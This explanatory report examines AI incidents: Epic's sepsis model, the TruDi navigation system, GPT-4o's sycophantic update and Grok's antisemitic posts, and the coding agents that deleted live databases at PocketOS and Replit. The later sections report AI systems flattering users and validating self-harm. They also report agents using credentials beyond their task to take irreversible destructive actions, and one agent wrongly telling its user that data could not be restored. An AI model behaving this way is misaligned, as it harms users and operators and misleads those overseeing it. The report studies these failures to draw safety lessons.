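A local test could easily have found each of these problems, but Epic did not have to prove that the model worked at each hospital that bought it, and the hospitals did not have to check before switching it on. Hospitals also had a reason to want the model, because federal agencies judge them on how they handle sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. Singh called for more regulatory oversight, and for open models that hospitals could easily test and turn off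 if they proved useless.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the 2021 analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals have to do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but that a higher one would work better for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers.

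It is true that a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. The AUC of 0.63 would not have changed, because it covers every possible threshold. The point about tuning is better, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on Epic's accuracy figures for the model as delivered. As for secrecy, access for customers did not let outside researchers check the figures, and the researchers who tested the model complained that its performance documents were confidential and had not been peer-reviewed.

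Singh said the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it begins, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ damage, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Three large independent tests came out in 2026, including *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The results below for the revised model all use Sepsis-3 and count each hospital visit once.

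| Study | Version and place | Visits | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Original, Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Revised and tuned, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised and tuned, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
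| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, not tuned, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised model is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients and set each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 7% and 14% of the patients the original flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those the revision flagged. The revision also lost little accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

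Their results also support local testing. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using one hospital system's threshold at the other would have produced far too many alarms or far too few. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that period, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

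Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the revised model on its own records and then ran it for more than five months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Most buyers of the original model had not taken these steps. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores with three common definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 on the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.85 on the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. A vendor and a critic could therefore honestly report different figures for the same software by using different definitions.

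The silent test also showed a possible sign of the old problem. Accuracy on Sepsis-3 held up when the researchers used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues object that most studies use only one score per patient, generally the highest. At Tufts, patients with sepsis stayed for nearly a week, while those without it typically left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The method also leaves out early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. The researchers therefore checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On that measure, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

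Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm muted a later correct one. These figures may understate how well the model performs at hospitals that tune it. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, over a 12-hour window, and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 at their four tuned sites. But nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly count better reflects what it is like to work with the model.

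None of the three tests measured whether the revised model saves lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised one.

### The TruDi navigation system

Surgeons who operate on the sinuses work close to the brain and to the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood. The TruDi Navigation System is meant to show them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in October 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

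Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

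Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had hers in May 2023. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both women.

Fernihough's suit, which makes the more detailed claims about the company, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool" and that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems. It also alleges that Acclarent "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market" and aimed for "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". If these claims are true, the case is a clear example of misaligned incentives leading to a premature release. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning, and could not see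 the supporting material because a court had restricted access to it.

The suit, as Reuters quotes it, does not specify which task the 80% accuracy target applied to. It might have been labelling structures on a scan, where a wrong label could be harmless or disastrous depending on the structure. So even if the target was real, it does not imply that the system misdirected one surgeon in five.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Integra said the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

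### What the reports can establish

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than 3 a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't give the risk per operation, because Reuters gives no figure for the number of operations. If surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA also cautions that reports often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about one event. Publicity about the new AI may have made surgeons more willing to report problems.

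It is also hard to tell which part of the system failed, if any did. Most reports describe errors in locating an instrument. Acclarent publicly describes the AI as recognising anatomy and planning routes, and the device was already a navigation system before AI was added. A tracking fault could therefore have nothing to do with machine learning. But showing an instrument's correct position against wrongly identified anatomy could mislead a surgeon just as badly.

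The Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024) records that Ralph wanted to question the company under oath before suing, to find out whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or the device. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", while the monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The lawyer also mentioned a voluntary recall that came with little explanation. The court refused the request because Ralph had not shown why she needed the answers before suing. It did not address whether the device was defective.

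The number of reports about an AI device can't be taken as the number of times its AI failed. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. As the manufacturer, Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, and it declined to explain each case fully.

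Recalls provide stronger evidence about AI devices in general, because they require a company to act. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, whose work Reuters cites, linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before sale. Their makers can instead point to an earlier authorised device, even one without AI. A hospital that buys such a device may be the first to find out how it performs on patients, as many buyers of the sepsis model were.

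### Missed warnings and visible injuries

If the sepsis model harmed patients, it did so mainly by failing to raise an alarm. Staff have no reason to report an alarm that did not go off, and the patient's record looks like any other case of sepsis recognised late. A stroke after sinus surgery with the navigation tool is hard to overlook, but investigators still have to work out what would have happened without the software.

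More is known about the sepsis model than about TruDi, largely because researchers knew how many hospital stays the model had scored. Michigan Medicine had stored the scores alongside its patients' diagnoses, so researchers could calculate how often the model succeeded and failed across 38,455 stays. The public evidence on TruDi consists of injuries and complaints, with no record of the operations that went well. Investigators would need the number of operations, the software version used in each, and a record of what the screen showed the surgeon; more reports of injuries and complaints would not be enough.

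Public archives are also slow to record such cases. The AI Incident Database covers Ralph's operation in *Incident 1436* (2026) and Fernihough's in *Incident 1528* (2026). Editors created the entries in March and June 2026, about three years or more after each operation, and both rely on press coverage that began with Reuters. The database accepts allegations, so the inclusion of these cases does not confirm that either was an AI accident.

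A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham might work for some surgical software too. Before anyone relied on a new version, a hospital could run it on scans from past operations and ask surgeons to check the anatomy it identified. It is not publicly known whether Acclarent did anything similar before it released the AI.

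## Chatbot updates that went wrong: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT before releasing it, unlike the many hospitals that switched on Epic's sepsis model without testing it first. The company finished the release on 25 April 2025 but began withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler. A chatbot's provider can change it for every user within hours, so a fault can reach all of them before anyone at the company notices.

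### How the update changed GPT-4o's training

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains and checks its updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

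OpenAI starts with a model that has had its basic training and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights help determine how the finished model behaves.

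The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the flattery further. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

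Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the totals are:

- frank reply: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.77
- flattering reply: (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.63

If the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.72 and the other reply 0.68. The flattering reply scores higher whenever that signal has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights, but the example shows that training can start to favour flattery without a coding mistake like the one that flipped the reward in OpenAI's earlier experiment.

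Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

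### What each check measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update before releasing it. The table's safety evaluation result comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). The rest of the table comes from OpenAI's second post.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tests, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
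| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test, a trial on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

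None of these tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their votes produces more flattery, and a trial that counts votes records this as an improvement. This is a common-cause failure, because one mistaken assumption about what approval means affected both the training and the test. A larger trial would probably have led to the same decision, since it would have measured the same thing more precisely.

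Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and accounts differ on how clearly they described it. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had more reason to delay the update than its post suggests.

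### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's test results were favourable, but a few experts had misgivings about the update. The company released it anyway, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Although a company can't cancel a release every time an employee has a bad feeling about it, the good results were weak evidence against the experts' concerns because the tests could not detect what was bothering them.

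The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, taking the update from a small trial to ChatGPT's user base of about 500 million people a week. Users complained right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Even a release to 5% of users, or 25 million people, would probably have produced enough complaints to stop the rollout at that point.

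Late on Sunday night, OpenAI reduced much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with a user's message. On Monday it began replacing the release with an earlier version. This rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore reduced the sycophancy for hundreds of millions of users but did not remove it.

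OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would:

- block a release over problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try an update before its general release
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The first of these is probably the most useful, because it applies to the decision that went wrong in April. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which is less reassuring because someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

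### Approval, engagement and the company's motives

OpenAI has acknowledged that it trained the model partly on users' approval. There is more dispute about whether it was also trying to keep people talking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees told them that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version than to the alternatives.

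OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people may return because they find it useful or because they have become dependent on it, and a return rate doesn't show which. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI and tested an earlier model's answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

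Neither OpenAI's posts nor the employees' accounts suggest that anyone made the April version flattering on purpose to increase use. OpenAI withdrew it within days despite its good numbers, which it might not have done if it cared only about engagement. The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that OpenAI treated approval and return visits as signs of quality without checking what produced them.

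OpenAI remained under pressure to attract users. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

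### Claims of psychological harm

The most serious claims concern GPT-4o in general more than the version that OpenAI withdrew in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had or was revealing mysteries of the universe.

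Adam Raine, a teenager in California, also began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and he killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for a noose. These conversations began before OpenAI released the April update, so the update cannot have started them, but earlier versions of GPT-4o may have contributed to his death.

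It is harder to say how often the chatbot makes someone ill. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This counts against treating heavy use as a sign of success, but heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more.

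OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The first figure includes people who would have been ill without the chatbot, so a comparison with similar people who did not use ChatGPT would be more informative.

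Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that OpenAI had the technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

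Seven more suits followed in November. They allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). That allegation concerns the model's launch in May 2024, so the expert testers' doubts about the April 2025 update can't prove it.

A California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

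In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge rejected the argument that the suit should not go ahead alongside a similar one in a state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. On 1 December families were still trying to establish in San Francisco whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

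OpenAI has admitted that it trained on the wrong mix of signals, had no release test for sycophancy and should not have released the April update. Those admissions do not show that the update, or GPT-4o in general, caused a particular death.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok has an account on X that replies publicly when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and repeating antisemitic stereotypes about a Jewish surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it also claimed to identify a woman in a video and tagged an apparently unrelated account. Some users were goading Grok, but it also made some offensive posts without such prompting. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

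According to xAI, the fault was outside the language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that ran before the model produced its reply. The update unexpectedly added instructions that xAI had stopped using. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on the afternoon of 8 July.

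To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. They traced the behaviour to three instructions:

1. Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
2. It should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.
3. It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

The company said these instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce users' views, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Grok was therefore sycophantic too, but a few sentences of instruction caused this, without any retraining.

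Another possible cause was a line that xAI had added to Grok's published system prompt over the preceding weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. NPR reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to come from this change, which xAI removed on 8 July. The timing fits xAI's later explanation better, because the wave of antisemitic posts came within hours of the code update, a day or more after the weekend change. But xAI ran the experiments itself, and the weekend line encouraged much the same behaviour as the old instructions, so the two may have worked together.

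### Why the safeguards from May did not help

Grok had failed in a similar way two months earlier. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed its prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

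xAI called the change unauthorised and said someone had circumvented its prompt review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It did not say what happened to the people involved. An employee had also changed the prompt in February, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said the employee had thought the change would help, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

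The May failure is harder to classify as an accident than the July one. Whoever changed the prompt evidently wanted Grok to take a particular position on South Africa, but probably did not intend it to bring up the subject when answering unrelated questions, such as those about baseball. It is not publicly known whether that person meant harm.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Neither measure covered the July incident, in which a separate piece of code added old instructions that were no longer in the published prompt. Reviewing edits to the prompt would not catch these instructions, and publishing it was of limited use because it did not show them. Outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims, which may be why they suspected it first.

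xAI said that it normally tested the whole bot, including its prompt and tools, before releasing changes. It did not say whether anyone had run those tests on the upstream code. Most likely nobody had, because the behaviour was blatant and xAI could later test its fix by simulating the threads that had set it off. A few hostile threads would probably have exposed the fault before release. xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them, and added monitoring and checks before release.

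A related problem soon appeared in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI released it without the safety report that leading AI companies typically publish. The model had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme in publicity about the first failure. It also looked for what Musk might have said on a topic and sided with him. xAI adjusted the prompts again, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

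### Staged release and rollback

OpenAI's tests ran as planned but did not measure sycophancy, so repeating them more carefully would not have stopped the update. The company needed a new test and a rule letting its experts block a release. At xAI, a small configuration change reached every user of the Grok bot without an adequate check. xAI already had tests that could probably have caught the fault, and it needed to apply them to any code that altered the model's instructions.

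Staged release would also have helped xAI more than OpenAI. If xAI had first applied its code change to a small share of replies, anyone monitoring them would have noticed the offensive posts. OpenAI did begin with a small group, but the flattery looked like success in that trial. It might have learned more by running a longer trial and asking participants what they had done on ChatGPT's advice.

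xAI's later safety framework (2025) includes measuring how prone its models are to sycophancy. It also presents Grok's public use on X as a way to observe risks and respond quickly. That can limit the damage, but only after people have seen the posts. In July, xAI noticed the problem in the morning but did not disable the bot until after 3 p.m.

It is still useful to be able to reverse a change quickly, and system prompts are especially quick to change because they require no retraining. OpenAI changed its system prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery before the full rollback. But an unreviewed prompt change had caused Grok's failure in May. Companies therefore need a fast way to restore a tested prompt, and a slower process with proper checks for introducing a new one.

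## Coding agents that damaged live systems: PocketOS and Amazon

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent can change or destroy a company's systems directly, whereas GPT-4o and Grok did harm through what people read.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it use tools. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a person stops it.

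Many of these steps involve other computers, which require a credential, often a token, which is a long string of characters that works as a password for software. The receiving computer checks whether the token is valid, but usually can't tell whether a person, a script or a model sent it. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect anything its permissions cover. If it can only edit a copy of some code, a bad mistake wastes an afternoon, but with an administrator's token the same mistake can take a company offline.

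Software companies try to limit such damage by testing changes in a staging environment separate from production, the live system customers use.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Press accounts of the deletion differ on which credential the agent used and which company's service that credential belonged to. Statements from the people involved are more reliable. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the deletion, and his hosting supplier, Railway, replied.

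PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it came across credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane said he had not known that it also gave access to everything else in the account, including the power to delete volumes. This broad access was a latent condition, harmless until the agent looked for a credential. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data, without asking for confirmation.

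It is less clear why a task in staging affected production. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane called this a confession. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that a model asked to explain itself only produces a plausible answer. The agent's statement about what it had assumed is therefore weak evidence, though a log of its commands could confirm that it skipped the checks.

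The agent also had written rules, including one it later quoted that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose, which a human engineer would have understood, more than its wording. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are advisory, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits.

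A developer might trust such rules for too long because any one developer may rarely see them fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent breaks them in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. On average, a developer who gives it 10 tasks a day would wait about 27 years for a failure, while a group of 10,000 such developers would see one a day.

Cursor also advertised protection that did not depend on the model following its instructions. Crane quoted its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also noted that in December 2025 a Cursor employee had acknowledged "a critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane had contacted lawyers and had reason to emphasise his suppliers' faults over his own. Many commenters were struck by how little responsibility he took.

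### The token and the backups

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required.

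Abdelwahab and Crane were partly discussing different limits. The project and workspace tokens that Abdelwahab described are limited in where they work, while Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do. Confining the token to staging would have protected the production database, but the token presumably could not then have managed the live site's web addresses. A production token could have managed them, but might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway did let users grant permissions individually, but through a separate method designed for outside applications.

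Customers who deleted a volume by hand through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone.

The backups were the next safeguard. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, and quoted Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". This is a common-cause failure, because one command removes both the data and its backups. Abdelwahab said the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer had asked for them. He did not specify which copy Railway used to restore the data.

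Those copies were no use to Crane on the Saturday. People were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup he could access was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

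Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggested, though the rental firms still lost a day's normal business. Railway changed its API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours, and delayed the deletion of backups.

### Permissions, confirmations and delays

Crane's first demand was that suppliers require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. Several programmers on Hacker News thought confirmations were the wrong remedy. One argued that the agent would have answered yes if the API had asked "Are you sure?", and that if deletion had taken two requests, it would have looked up the second and sent it. This is a good objection to confirmations the agent can complete itself, but a weaker one to a message sent to someone's phone.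 Another commenter pointed out that programs routinely delete things automatically, which would be impossible if a human had to check every deletion.

One programmer described a compromise from their own work in which the first deletion request only returns a list of what would be lost and a one-time code, and a second request must include that code to delete anything. This might have helped PocketOS if the agent really had mistaken production for staging, because the list could have revealed the mistake. It would do little to restrain an agent that already knew what it was deleting.

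Some developers require their agent to get approval before it runs each command. This gives a careful person a chance to stop a bad command, but after several hundred harmless requests, many people will probably approve the next one without reading it, much as hospital staff come to ignore sepsis alarms.

A delay is more robust because it works even if the agent is wrong and nobody is watching. Crane had noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within 10 minutes, so a 48-hour window would have made the accident only an annoyance. The main drawbacks are a little extra storage and a wait for customers who want their data deleted immediately, perhaps for privacy reasons. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay.

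Narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion, but they are harder to apply than they sound. Crane never gave the agent the token it used. An agent that can read a developer's files has, in effect, every permission attached to the credentials in them, so a company has to restrict which credentials are on the machine as well as which ones it gives the agent. The simplest way is to run the agent on a separate machine that holds only the credentials for its task. A backup with another supplier, under a different credential, then lets the company recover its data if it sets the permissions wrongly.

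A similar accident in July 2025 had shown the value of separating development and production environments. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding and hosting company. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. As at PocketOS, the main barrier was written instructions, which failed. But the Replit agent did not have to search for a credential, because the setup let it work directly on the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which protects users who never think about permissions.

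Even a sensible rule about destructive actions can have gaps. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's own AI agent asks the user to review all destructive operations. In May 2026 a Railway customer, siriuswitje (2026), complained in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that this agent had disconnected a volume containing 433 MiB of data from a database and attached an empty one. The complaint is unverified. If it is accurate, the agent left the database empty without deleting anything, which a review limited to deletions would miss.

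### Amazon's outages and its denials

The Amazon case is harder to assess, because most of the public evidence comes from anonymous employees and leaked documents, and the company disputes much of it. Amazon also sells one of the tools involved, so it has a commercial reason to deny that the tool was at fault.

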